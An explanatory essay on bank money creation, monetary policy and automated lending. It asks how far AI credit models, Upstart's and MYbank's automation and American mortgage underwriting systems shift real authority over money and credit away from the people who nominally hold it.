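# Could AI systems come to control the money supply or the allocation of credit?

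## Who controls money and credit now, and what would AI control mean?

The money supply is the money that the public holds. In a modern economy, most of it is bank deposits, which are entries in commercial banks' books, and the rest is cash. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), a Bank of England article, reports that deposits made up 97% of the money supply in Britain in December 2013. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) uses a similar measure for the United States, M2, which includes cash, everyday deposits and small savings products. Credit allocation means who gets loans, how much they get and at what price. Central banks influence money and credit through the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that they set to affect borrowing and inflation.

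Lenders already use algorithms to score applicants, trading firms use them to buy and sell securities, and central bank staff use them in forecasting. Whether AI systems could come to control the money supply or the allocation of credit depends on who controls money and credit today and on what would count as control by an AI system.

### How a loan creates money

McLeay and colleagues explain that a bank creates a deposit when it makes a loan. Many people picture the reverse, with banks first collecting savings and then lending them out.

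Suppose a customer borrows 10,000 dollars from a bank to buy a car. The bank records the loan as an asset, because the customer owes it that sum, and credits 10,000 dollars to the customer's account without taking money from anyone else's. The new deposit is a liability for the bank, because the bank owes that money to the customer. The customer now has a deposit and a debt of the same size. Neither party is any richer, but the public holds 10,000 dollars more money than before.

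The borrower then pays a car dealer who has an account at another bank. The two banks settle in reserves, the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another. The borrower's bank cancels the borrower's deposit and transfers 10,000 dollars of reserves to the dealer's bank, which credits the dealer's account. The last row of the table shows the borrower paying off the loan with money earned in the meantime, ignoring interest.

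| Step | Borrower's bank | Borrower | Dealer's bank | Money supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank makes the loan | Loan +10,000; deposit owed +10,000 | Deposit +10,000; debt +10,000 | No change | +10,000 |
| The borrower pays the dealer | Reserves −10,000; deposit owed −10,000 | Deposit −10,000; car +10,000 | Reserves +10,000; deposit owed +10,000 | No change |
| The borrower repays the loan | Loan −10,000; deposit owed −10,000 | Deposit −10,000; debt −10,000 | No change | −10,000 |

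The payment moves reserves from one bank to the other without changing their total. Households and firms have no accounts at the central bank, so a bank cannot lend its reserves to them, and reserves are not part of the money supply. Repaying the loan destroys the money it created.

Some textbooks instead describe a money multiplier. If banks must hold reserves equal to a fraction r of their deposits, and the central bank supplies a quantity R of reserves, deposits can grow to R/r. With r at 10%, 1,000 dollars of reserves would support 10,000 dollars of deposits, and the central bank could set the money supply by choosing R. McLeay and colleagues reject this account. They argue that banks first decide how much they can lend at a profit, and the central bank then normally supplies whatever reserves they want at its chosen interest rate. When they wrote, the Bank of England had no formal reserve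 requirement. For the United States, they cite Carpenter and Demiralp, who found that changes in reserves were unrelated to changes in lending.

### Who limits the quantity

A bank that creates deposits by lending still cannot lend as much as it likes. In the car loan example, the bank kept the loan but lost the reserves. If it kept lending this way, it would run out of reserves, so it has to attract deposits from savers or borrow from other banks, and pay interest on that money. To find more borrowers, it must also charge less than its competitors. Higher funding costs and lower loan rates both reduce its margin, until making another loan would be unprofitable.

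Regulators also set capital rules, which require a bank to have enough of its owners' money at stake to absorb losses before they reach depositors. If the requirement were 8%, for example (actual requirements vary with the risk of the loan), the bank would need 800 dollars of capital to back the car loan. A bank with none to spare would have to raise more or turn the customer away. Capital rules therefore limit lending even though no one sets a figure for the money supply.

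Borrowers matter too, because no bank can create a deposit for a customer who does not want a loan. The people whom borrowers pay also matter. McLeay and colleagues give the example of someone who takes out a mortgage to buy a house. If the seller uses the proceeds to pay off an existing mortgage, the new money disappears almost at once. If the seller has no debts, the money stays in circulation and may push up spending and prices.

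Competition restrains lending less when all banks expand together. Each bank loses deposits to the others but gains some of theirs, so none runs short as a bank expanding alone would. McLeay and colleagues note that a shared belief that lending has become safer can set off such an expansion, and that some people explain the lending boom before the 2008 financial crisis this way. The belief could have the same effect whether loan officers picked it up from one another or lenders got it from similar software.

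The central bank influences all of this through the policy rate. It is the only supplier of reserves, so it can choose the interest it pays on them. A bank that earns 4% on reserves has little reason to lend to anybody for less, and the central bank's rate feeds through to mortgages, business loans and savings accounts. In the United States the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the rate. On 28 October 2026 it kept its target at 3¾ to 4 percent, and Warsh (2026) observed in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since the committee's move in September. The committee had changed the interest rate, and lenders and borrowers decided among themselves how much to lend and borrow. A shortage of reserves is very unlikely to have caused the tightening, because the committee had reaffirmed in June that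 it would keep reserves ample (Reuters, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*, 2026).

A central bank does add a chosen quantity of money in one case, quantitative easing, when it buys assets, mostly government bonds, from investors outside the banking system. If the Bank of England buys a billion pounds of bonds from a pension fund, the fund's bank credits the fund with a billion pounds of new deposits, and the Bank of England credits that bank with a billion pounds of new reserves. The total can still differ from the planned amount, because companies that find it cheaper to issue bonds may use the proceeds to pay off bank loans, which destroys deposits.

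### Why central banks gave up money targets

Central banks once tried to steer the quantity of money. The case for doing so rests on the identity that money multiplied by velocity equals spending, where velocity is the ratio of spending to money. If velocity holds steady, a central bank that wants spending to grow by 5% a year can aim for 5% money growth. But if velocity falls by 3%, spending grows by only about 2%, even though the central bank has met its target for money growth.

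That is roughly what went wrong in the United States, according to Bernanke (2006), then the Fed's chairman, in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve*. The Fed began reporting annual targets for money growth to Congress in 1975, as ranges 2 to 3 percentage points wide, and did not routinely meet them. It came closest to controlling the money supply between 1979 and 1982, when Paul Volcker's FOMC managed a measure of bank reserves to slow money growth. Inflation fell, but as banks introduced new kinds of account and customers moved their balances, the link between spending and M1 (cash and checking deposits) broke down. The Fed dropped its M1 targets in 1987.

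The broader M2 did little better. It grew so slowly in the early 1990s that a Fed model based on it would have predicted deflation for 1991 and 1992 if staff had not overridden it with their own judgment. The FOMC stopped setting ranges for M2 growth after the legal duty to report them lapsed in 2000. In late 2003, M2 shrank faster than at any time since 1959, with no evident effect on prices or spending.

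Bernanke's history covers the United States, but McLeay and colleagues describe the same outcome more widely, with most central banks now working through short-term interest rates. The money supply is still discussed, and Campbell (2026) put it in a July headline, *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh*, but the FOMC still announces its decisions as an interest rate.

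A machine-learning model, which derives its predictions from data instead of a hand-written formula, might well track velocity more closely than the equations of the 1980s did, but accuracy alone would not make a money target reliable. Under what Bernanke calls the Goodhart-Lucas law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers exploit it. He thought the law explained little of the American trouble with money targets, because the Fed had barely exploited the relationship between money and spending. A system that used this relationship to set policy every day would exploit it much more, making a breakdown more likely.

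### Lending decisions govern both

The money supply depends on the policy rate, capital rules, many separate lending decisions and the demand for loans, so there is no single control for an AI to take over. The lending decisions deserve the most attention here because, within a bank, allocating credit and creating money are largely the same act. The officer who approved the car loan both chose a borrower and created 10,000 dollars. If a bank loosens its approval standard and grants a thousand more such loans, it adds 10 million dollars to deposits until the borrowers repay.

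Money creation and credit allocation do not overlap completely. A lender that is not a bank, such as a credit fund, passes on deposits that already exist, so it allocates credit without creating money. Banks also create deposits when they buy bonds from the public, without anyone applying for a loan.

Control of loan approvals would also give an AI system more control over who gets credit than over total lending. If lenders everywhere became too generous, the central bank could raise the policy rate and regulators could raise capital requirements, and lending would slow. Neither tool identifies particular applicants whom a lender wrongly refused, so the system could change who gets credit while total lending stayed roughly where the central bank wanted it.

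### What would count as control

A bank's board has legal control over its lending but sees almost none of the loans. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a theory on this gap between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, which here covers the legal right to set the objective, make the decision and overrule it. Real authority is effective influence over what is decided, whoever holds that right.

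Their model has a principal, say a bank's head of lending, and a subordinate who brings her proposals. She studies a case and learns the best choice with probability E. He does so with probability e. If she knows the best choice she takes it, and it is worth B to her. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

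EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what her own study costs her. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Each unit increase in the superior's chance of being informed is worth (1 − eα)B to her. If her subordinate is right about the facts 90% of the time and α is 0.8, this is 0.28B. If e is 0.99 and α is 0.95, it is about 0.06B. The superior therefore gains less from checking a better subordinate, and his real authority grows even though nobody has transferred any right to him. Overload and urgent decisions also increase his real authority.

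One part of the theory, which was written about people, applies poorly to software. Aghion and Tirole find a benefit in giving formal authority away, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects. Overruling a credit model does not reduce its effort. That removes one of the main reasons for handing over the right to decide, and it suggests that people could keep formal authority over software with fewer drawbacks than over staff. The arithmetic of checking applies much better. Software has no career to advance, but α still falls below 1 when a developer gives it an objective that only roughly matches what the lender wants.

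Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can intervene afterwards, at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the damage exceeds that cost. If undoing an AI system's decision costs a bank 50,000 dollars, the bank will let stand any error that does less than 50,000 dollars of damage.

These ideas give us a scale with four degrees of control and three tests for placing a system on it: who sets its objective, who can overrule it, and whether anyone does so in practice. The examples in the table come from lending, but the scale applies equally to trading or setting the policy rate.

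| Degree | Example | Who sets the objective? | Who can overrule? | Does anyone do so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software recommends, and an officer decides each loan | The lender | The officer, on every loan | Yes, if the officer really reads the file |
| Delegated decision | Software approves loans without case-by-case approval, under rules that people can change | The lender | Managers, who can reopen a case or change the rules | On some cases |
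| Dependence | The lender has no staff left who could assess applications without the software | The lender, in law | Managers, in law | Rarely, for want of time, skill or a fallback |
| Loss of the ability to change the objective or withdraw the system | Software runs on with no means for anyone to amend or stop it | Nobody any longer | Nobody | No one can |

People keep formal authority through the first three degrees. But they can lose real authority much earlier, even when the AI only gives advice, if the officer signs whatever it recommends. Knowing how often the officer overrules the system is not enough to tell whether this has happened, because an officer who overrules one recommendation in a hundred may be supervising an excellent system or rubber-stamping a poor one. Someone also has to check whether the officer catches the bad recommendations.

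Asking who sets the objective also helps avoid mistaking a transfer of control between people for control by AI. If a software company chooses what a lender's system maximises, and the lender cannot change it, control has moved from the lender to the company. That may be a serious problem, but AI control in the strict sense begins only where no person or institution can change the objective or withdraw the system. Dependence on an AI system comes closest to this without a visible change in the law.

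Human control of the policy rate is a benchmark for judging AI control. Congress set maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as the Fed's objectives in a 1977 amendment to the Federal Reserve Act. The 12 voters on the FOMC, which sets the rate, can reject any proposal put to them, and they do disagree. Two voted against the October 2026 decision, according to The Business Times' *After Fed’s expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture of US economy*. One of them, Lisa Cook, wanted a higher rate even though President Trump, who was campaigning to remove her, did not want one.

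### Rules, models and agents

"Algorithm" covers three kinds of system, and people would have to intervene at a different point in each. One is a fixed rule, where a person has written out every step, such as "decline the application if debt payments exceed 40% of income" or a formula that calculates the policy rate from inflation and output. Anyone who dislikes the result can find the line that produced it and change it.

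People choose the data for a machine-learning model and what it should predict, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A training procedure then finds a pattern that no one wrote and that may be hard to state in words. The lender can retrain the model, move the cut-off score or stop using the model, but there is no single line of code to correct. The model produces a number, and something else, often a fixed rule with a cut-off, turns that number into a loan or a refusal.

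An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Many agents run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions, reason and use software tools. An agent asked to find a company cheaper finance might collect offers, fill in applications and move funds between accounts. The company chooses the agent's goal and permissions but may not foresee its steps, so the company's control depends on limiting what the agent can access and being able to stop it partway through.

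How much control a system has depends on whether people can overrule it, change it or switch it off, not on what kind of system it is. An agent that drafts loan proposals for an officer to accept or reject is giving advice, however capable it is, but a ten-line rule that nobody can amend or switch off has full control over the decisions it makes.

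## How does an algorithm decide a loan, and how many loans are decided that way?

In a typical automated loan decision, a model estimates how likely the applicant is to default (fail to repay as agreed). Fixed rules then use that estimate to determine whether the loan is approved, the interest rate and the maximum amount.

Some lenders now automate most of their loans. Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies lending models to banks, says more than 90% of its loans are automated. Surveys of the wider industry count firms or AI systems instead of loans, so they don't show what share of all loans is automated.

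### From an application to a probability

Suppose a customer applies to a bank for a $10,000 car loan. The bank's software takes her income and employment from her application and adds a credit report, which records her past borrowing and repayments. It may also check her identity and look at her bank transactions.

The bank then needs a probability of default. A common method is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability p between 0 and 1:

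z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here each x is a fact, each b is a weight, b₀ is a starting value and e is about 2.718. A computer picks the weights that make the known repayments and defaults on past loans most likely. The weights in this example are invented, and a real model would use many more facts.

| Fact | Her value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −3.8 |
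| Debt payments as a percentage of income | 30 | +0.03 | +0.9 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Years in her current job | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −2.6 |

Her probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^2.6), or about 6.9%. If the model is right, about seven in every hundred applicants like her will default. Without the missed payment, her score would be −3.3 and her probability of default would be 3.6%.

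### From a probability to a loan

The bank can now work out a price. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she repays everything in one payment after a year. For each dollar it lends, the bank charges interest r, pays c for funds and running costs, and recovers a fraction R if she defaults. It breaks even when

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + c.

If c is 5% and the bank recovers half the loan after a default, it needs to charge her 9.1% to break even. A riskier applicant would have to pay more.

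Often the bank cannot keep raising the rate, because of the law, its competitors or its own policy. If the most it can charge is 12%, the same equation gives the highest probability of default that it can accept without expecting a loss:

p* = (r − c) / (1 + r − R) = 0.07 / 0.62 ≈ 11.3%.

The central bank also affects individual applicants through p*. If a higher policy rate adds one percentage point to the lending bank's costs, p* falls to 9.7%. The bank would then expect to lose money on an applicant with a 10% probability of default, even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

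Many lenders refuse a loan if the applicant's probability of default is above a set cut-off. The next table shows how different cut-offs would affect 1,000 hypothetical applicants who each want to borrow $10,000.

| Cut-off | Approved | Expected defaults | Default rate among those approved | Total lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | $4.0 million |
| 8% | 650 | 23 | 3.5% | $6.5 million |
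| 12% | 800 | 38 | 4.8% | $8.0 million |
| 20% | 920 | 57 | 6.2% | $9.2 million |

Every row uses the same model and the same estimates. Moving the cut-off from 8% to 12% adds 150 borrowers, and the bank expects 15 of them, or 10%, to default. The expected default rate for the whole group rises only to 4.8%. The change also creates $1.5 million in extra deposits. The car buyer gets her loan at every cut-off except 4%.

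Managers at the lender normally choose the cut-off, within board-approved risk limits. Software can search for the most profitable cut-off, but someone still has to decide how much loss the lender will tolerate and whether to favor growth or safety. A lender that buys a finished product may accept the supplier's cut-off, which gives the supplier much of the real authority over who gets a loan.

Managers will eventually notice if the cut-off is too loose, because too many loans go bad, but a cut-off that is too strict is harder to spot because the lender doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to accept the losses.

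The loan limit usually depends on income as well as risk. Suppose the car buyer earns 4,000 dollars a month and already pays 1,200 on other debts. A rule that caps debt payments at 40% of income leaves her 400 a month for the new loan. That would repay a loan of about 12,600 dollars over three years at 9.1%, so her request for 10,000 passes.

Some applications still go to a person. The bank might approve everyone below 6%, refuse everyone above 10% and refer those in between to a loan officer. With those cutoffs, an officer would review the car buyer's file. The bank would probably also refer anyone whose identity or income the software could not confirm. American mortgage lenders use automated underwriting systems, which likewise recommend either approval or further review.

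Referring a narrower band of applicants to staff saves them time, but they can catch the model's mistakes only within that band. An officer who sees only applicants the model scored between 6% and 10% will never see one it wrongly scored at 2%.

### What trees and neural networks add

Logistic regression in this simple form adds 0.7 to the score of every applicant who missed a payment. But a missed payment may mean little for someone with few debts and a lot for someone who is already struggling. A decision tree can account for this difference by asking a series of questions, such as whether debt payments exceed 35% of the applicant's income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment.

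A tree ensemble combines many such trees, often hundreds. In gradient boosting, one version of this, the computer adds trees one at a time and fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of AI uses across finance, more than any other type of model. A neural network passes data through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. It can work directly on material such as a long list of bank transactions, which a person would otherwise have to summarise first.

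These models can rank applicants more accurately where combinations of facts matter, but each fact no longer adds a fixed amount to the score. The table below shows an invented model with only two facts. Each cell gives the score and the probability of default.

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | −3.0 (4.7%) | −2.7 (6.3%) |
| High debt | −2.7 (6.3%) | −1.4 (19.8%) |

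An applicant with high debt and a missed payment scores 1.6 points worse than someone with neither. The missed payment accounts for 0.3 points of that difference if we add it before the debt, and 1.3 points if we add it after. Shapley values, a method of explanation borrowed from game theory, average over every possible order and assign 0.8 points to each fact.

The two values add up to the right total, but they could mislead the applicant. If she had not missed the payment, her score would have improved by 1.3 points, not 0.8, and her probability of default would have been 6.3% instead of 19.8%. A real model may have hundreds of facts and too many orders to check, so software usually estimates the values. Even exact values only describe how the model reached its number and do not show that missed payments cause defaults.

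The Bank of England found that 81% of the firms using AI had some method of explaining it. Feature importance, which ranks facts by how much they matter to the model in general, was used by 72%, and Shapley values by 64%. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which ran the survey with FT Longitude, sell AI products to banks, and a stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual use. American lenders, for example, must give refused applicants the main reasons, which makes a wholly opaque model awkward to use.

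### Lenders that automate almost everything

Upstart connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions that use its models. In the third quarter of 2026, its marketplace produced 574,089 loans worth 4.1 billion dollars, an average of roughly 7,100 dollars. The company says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart".

That percentage is a share of the loans Upstart originated, not of all the applications it received. Upstart divides the number of loans that needed no human involvement by Upstart by the total number it originated, leaving out its revolving credit line. This excludes applicants who were refused or who gave up when the company asked for more documents. For a personal loan to count as fully automated, the automated process has to run from the first rate request until the borrower receives the money. For a car loan, it has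 to run only until approval, so the loan can count even if an employee steps in later.

The measure also counts loans instead of dollars. Suppose a lender makes 950 personal loans of 7,000 dollars without human help, and 50 home loans of 100,000 dollars that employees review. It has automated 95% of its loans but only 57% of the dollars it lends. Upstart makes larger loans secured on cars and homes, and finanzen.at's *Upstart* (2026) attributes the improved margins on these loans to automated underwriting and lower spending on manual review, so employees were evidently still reviewing some of them.

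Even when individual loans are fully automated, people still make many decisions about the lending programme as a whole. Upstart regularly adjusts its model to its latest assessment of the economy, which affects the pricing and approval of new loans. In its November release on lending volumes, Upstart (2026) put its index of economic risk at 1.53, up from 1.49 in October, where 1.0 represents a normal economy. If the car buyer's 6.9% had been an estimate for normal times, multiplying it by 1.53 would give 10.6%. A lender with an 8% cut-off would then refuse her, even though her finances had not changed. Because many lenders use Upstart's models, its assessment of the economy can tighten or loosen credit at many of them at once.

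Partner banks can resist this, since they are the lenders and can set their own limits, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum loan amount. They can also leave the partnership. That would be fairly easy for a credit union that still has loan officers, but one that had let them all go would be close to the dependence described earlier.

Investors also affect how much is lent, because most of the money is not Upstart's. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing, shows 1.06 billion dollars of loans on its own books at the end of June, about a quarter of what its marketplace lent in the following three months. In the same filing, Upstart forecasts that personal loans made in five quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding the smallest loans, will earn less than the returns targeted when they were made. Disappointed investors can demand a higher return or stop buying loans. They would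 then reduce lending without reviewing any applications, however many borrowers the model would approve.

Upstart's role in creating money may soon grow. According to finanzen.at, Upstart plans to open its own bank in early 2027 and fund loans with customers' deposits. Loans that the new bank made and kept would add to the money supply, whereas a partner bank's loan no longer adds to it once a credit fund buys the loan with an existing deposit. The bank would also be subject to capital rules and supervision, which would give people some new ways to restrain the model's lending.

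In China, MYbank, an online bank affiliated with the payments company Ant Group, automates lending to small businesses in much the same way. It describes its process as "3-1-0": three minutes to apply, one second to approve and no human involvement. The bank can use sales and payment records in place of the accounts and collateral that small shops often lack. As with Upstart, the automation covers the handling of applications, and the bank's managers can still change the model, the limits or the amount of money available to lend.

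### What the British surveys count

Upstart and MYbank built their businesses around automation, so we can learn little from them about ordinary banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the Bank and the FCA's fourth survey on the subject, which covered insurers, investment firms and payment companies as well as lenders. Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that participation was voluntary, so firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

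Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that, even counting firms' plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

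The 2024 survey asked more broadly about automated decisions by any kind of AI. Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank of England describes "24% of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to people. Taken literally, this is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all uses, though the Bank may have meant 24% of all uses.

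The 2% was a share of AI uses in the 2024 survey, but a share of firms with a particular kind of agent in the 2026 survey. A gradient-boosting model that approves loans by itself is not an agent, so the 2026 figure may not include it.

Neither figure measures the share of loans that software decides. Imagine a bank with 50 AI systems, of which 49 draft emails, summarise documents or flag suspicious payments for staff. The last one decides all of the bank's personal loans by itself, yet 2% of the bank's AI uses are fully autonomous. If a second bank's one autonomous system blocked stolen cards, it could have the same 2% while loan officers decided every loan.

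The ten respondents with the most AI also skew the results, because they accounted for 43% of all systems in 2026 and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters, for example to its customers or its finances. In 2024, firms rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high, with high ratings most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. A loan model is therefore more likely than an email tool to be rated highly material, but the survey did not report how autonomous the highly material uses were.

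The surveys provide more evidence on whether firms could manage without their suppliers. The next table compares the editions. The respondents and some of the questions changed between editions, so small differences may mean little.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI from outside suppliers | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Top three cloud suppliers' share | 73% | 79% |
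| Top three model suppliers' share | 44% | 54% |

The last two rows show shares of the supplier relationships that firms reported, not of spending or loans. The top three data suppliers also had a 33% share in 2024. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems in 2026.

Firms understand AI systems bought from suppliers less well than those they build themselves. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributed the lack of full understanding largely to models bought from suppliers. Two years later, according to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

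Firms also described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. They are legally free to switch, yet most do not know whether they could in practice. This is evidence of growing dependence. The small number of fully autonomous systems is weaker evidence against it, because a firm can depend on software that only gives advice.

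Banks elsewhere expect to delegate much more to AI. In the survey that IT-Online reports, 299 of the 300 banks already used AI somewhere in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031. Yet 42% had no defined way to shut off a model that crossed preset limits. Such a bank could still have people review applications if it had kept enough loan officers.

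## Do lending algorithms change how much credit flows and to whom?

The best evidence comes from American mortgages, where lenders have used automated underwriting systems since the mid-1990s. The two dominant systems are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector (now Loan Product Advisor). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders used one system or the other for around two thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), a Dallas Fed working paper revised in May 2026.

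Changes to the rules in these systems have led lenders to make larger loans and approve more applicants. It is less clear that software treats applicants more equally than loan officers do.

### Why lenders follow the recommendation

The lender enters the applicant's income, debts, savings, down payment and credit history, and Desktop Underwriter returns two results. The first is "approve" or "refer", depending on the estimated risk of default. The second is "eligible" or "ineligible", depending on whether the loan meets the rules of the programme that would buy or insure it. In an example from a 2021 draft by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, an applicant has a low default risk but debt payments above a cap of 50% of income. The result is "approve/ineligible", and the applicant may have to borrow less or pay off other debts first.

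Neither result binds the lender. The lender's underwriter makes the final decision after checking the documents and the value of the house. But a lender that gets "approve/eligible" can normally sell the loan to Fannie Mae and use the cash to lend again. If it goes ahead without that result, it may have to keep the loan for up to 30 years and bear any losses. Lenders that are not banks have even more reason to follow the result, because they have no deposits to fund the loans they keep. They borrow for a short time to make a mortgage and repay the money when they sell it.

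Lenders also use the systems for loans they don't intend to sell. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that lenders had used an automated system on 77% of the loans they kept. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards were the industry's benchmark before either company had software, so a favourable result was a convenient sign of a sound loan.

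### New rules and larger loans

In the early 1990s, underwriters worked mostly by hand from written guidelines, which typically kept a borrower's total debt payments below 36% of income. Freddie Mac studied which past loans had gone bad and built the results into a new system, Loan Prospector, which could offset a heavy debt burden against a strong credit record, a large down payment or plenty of savings. According to one 1996 press account, it accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took 72% of their income.

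Desktop Underwriter at first mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing guidelines and adopted statistical rules only around 1997. For a few years, then, two groups of lenders had automated underwriting, but only one of them had new standards. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to separate the effect of the new standards from the effect of faster processing.

The comparison would be misleading if lenders that already wanted to lend more had picked Loan Prospector for its looser rules. But lenders seem to have chosen mainly based on which company they already sold their loans to. Fleet Mortgage, for example, sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae and started with Desktop Underwriter. When Johnson and Tzur-Ilan predicted each lender's choice from its 1992 loan sales and used the prediction in place of the actual choice, they got very similar results.

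Their main sample has about 675,000 home-purchase loans from 1992 to 1996. They compared loans that were made in the same year and ZIP code, went to borrowers in the same income group, and were sold to the same type of buyer. The data did not include debt payments, so they counted a loan as high if it exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's income. At the mortgage rates of the time, the yearly cost of a loan, including property tax and insurance, was about 11% of the amount borrowed, so a loan of 2.5 times income took about 27.5% of income. A household whose other debt payments took 8.5% of its income would just reach the old 36% limit.

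After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, the share of large loans rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 22%. The average loan grew by about 5% of the borrower's annual income. For a household earning $50,000, that is an extra $2,500 on a loan of about $100,000. The increase was no larger for low earners than for high earners. It was close to zero for loans that still had to satisfy someone else's rules, such as those sold to Fannie Mae, as we would expect if the new standards caused the increase.

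The study still finds an increase in high loans, but the estimate has shrunk between versions. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, a 2024 version, put the increase at around 30%, and *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, the December 2025 version, put it at 17%.

Processing got only a little faster at both groups of lenders. The time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days at lenders using Loan Prospector and by 3.0 days at lenders using Desktop Underwriter. Refusals came 11 days sooner at the first group and 6 days sooner at the second.

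The study does not estimate the change in total mortgage lending. Extra mortgages also might not increase the money supply for long, because lenders may sell them to investors who pay with existing deposits.

### House prices

If borrowers can all borrow more, they may just bid up the price of the same houses. To test this, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared ZIP codes by the market share that early adopters of Loan Prospector had held in 1993, before the system existed. Where that share was 4.4 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), house prices had risen by an extra 1.8% by 1996. They found no such effect for similar lenders that adopted neither system early. They also found none for early users of Desktop Underwriter, so faster processing alone did not raise prices.

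The national effect is much harder to estimate. If every later adopter had the same effect as the early ones, the two systems would account for 16% growth in American house prices between 1993 and 2005. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan warn that this estimate relies on strong assumptions. For instance, if the supply of funds for mortgages had been fixed, looser standards everywhere would have pushed up interest rates, and national prices would have risen by less.

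Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded in 2019 that the new technology did not materially affect house prices. They assumed that lenders adopted it as soon as it came out, and noted that prices had not grown faster in low-income areas, where they expected the most new credit. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that credit grew at all income levels and that adoption was slow. A Loan Prospector approval cost about 400 dollars in late 1995, and neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac accepted the other's approvals. Lenders used the systems for less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997, but for just over 60% by 2001. Their reply answers the objection about low-income areas well, but it does not make the national figure more certain.

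The systems also made house prices in different places move together more. As with Upstart's models, a change in the software's rules simultaneously affects every lender that uses it, even lenders in different cities. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the correlation in annual house price growth between pairs of counties. Their estimate implies that this correlation would rise by 0.27 if one early Loan Prospector lender had 10% of the market in one county and a different one had 10% in the other.

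Few pairs of counties had nearly that much in common, though. The correlation rose by only about 0.01 for a one-standard-deviation increase in shared use of Loan Prospector. Shared use of Desktop Underwriter had no clear effect until the authors added data from 1999 to 2003, by which time its statistical rules were similar to Loan Prospector's.

### The 2017 update

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a July 2017 update to Desktop Underwriter that removed undisclosed restrictions on some applicants. Fannie Mae had included the restrictions because misreported incomes and debts before the 2008 crisis had made its risk estimates unreliable. Before the update, only about half of the applicants whose debt payments exceeded 45% of income got a favourable recommendation. Afterwards, they got one about as often as other applicants.

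Rahman compared counties where lenders relied heavily on Desktop Underwriter with counties where they relied on it less. He estimates that the update raised the mortgage approval rate by 5 percentage points in a county where lenders relied entirely on the system, and by 2.3 points at the actual level of use. Two years later, the newly favoured borrowers were no more likely than others to be behind on their payments, which suggests that the old restrictions had shut out people who would have repaid.

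The update had a smaller effect in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and a larger effect where lenders could complete an application without human involvement. Loan officers may have been gathering extra information and approving some good borrowers whom the software had turned down. These counties may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with software having more real authority where fewer people work alongside it.

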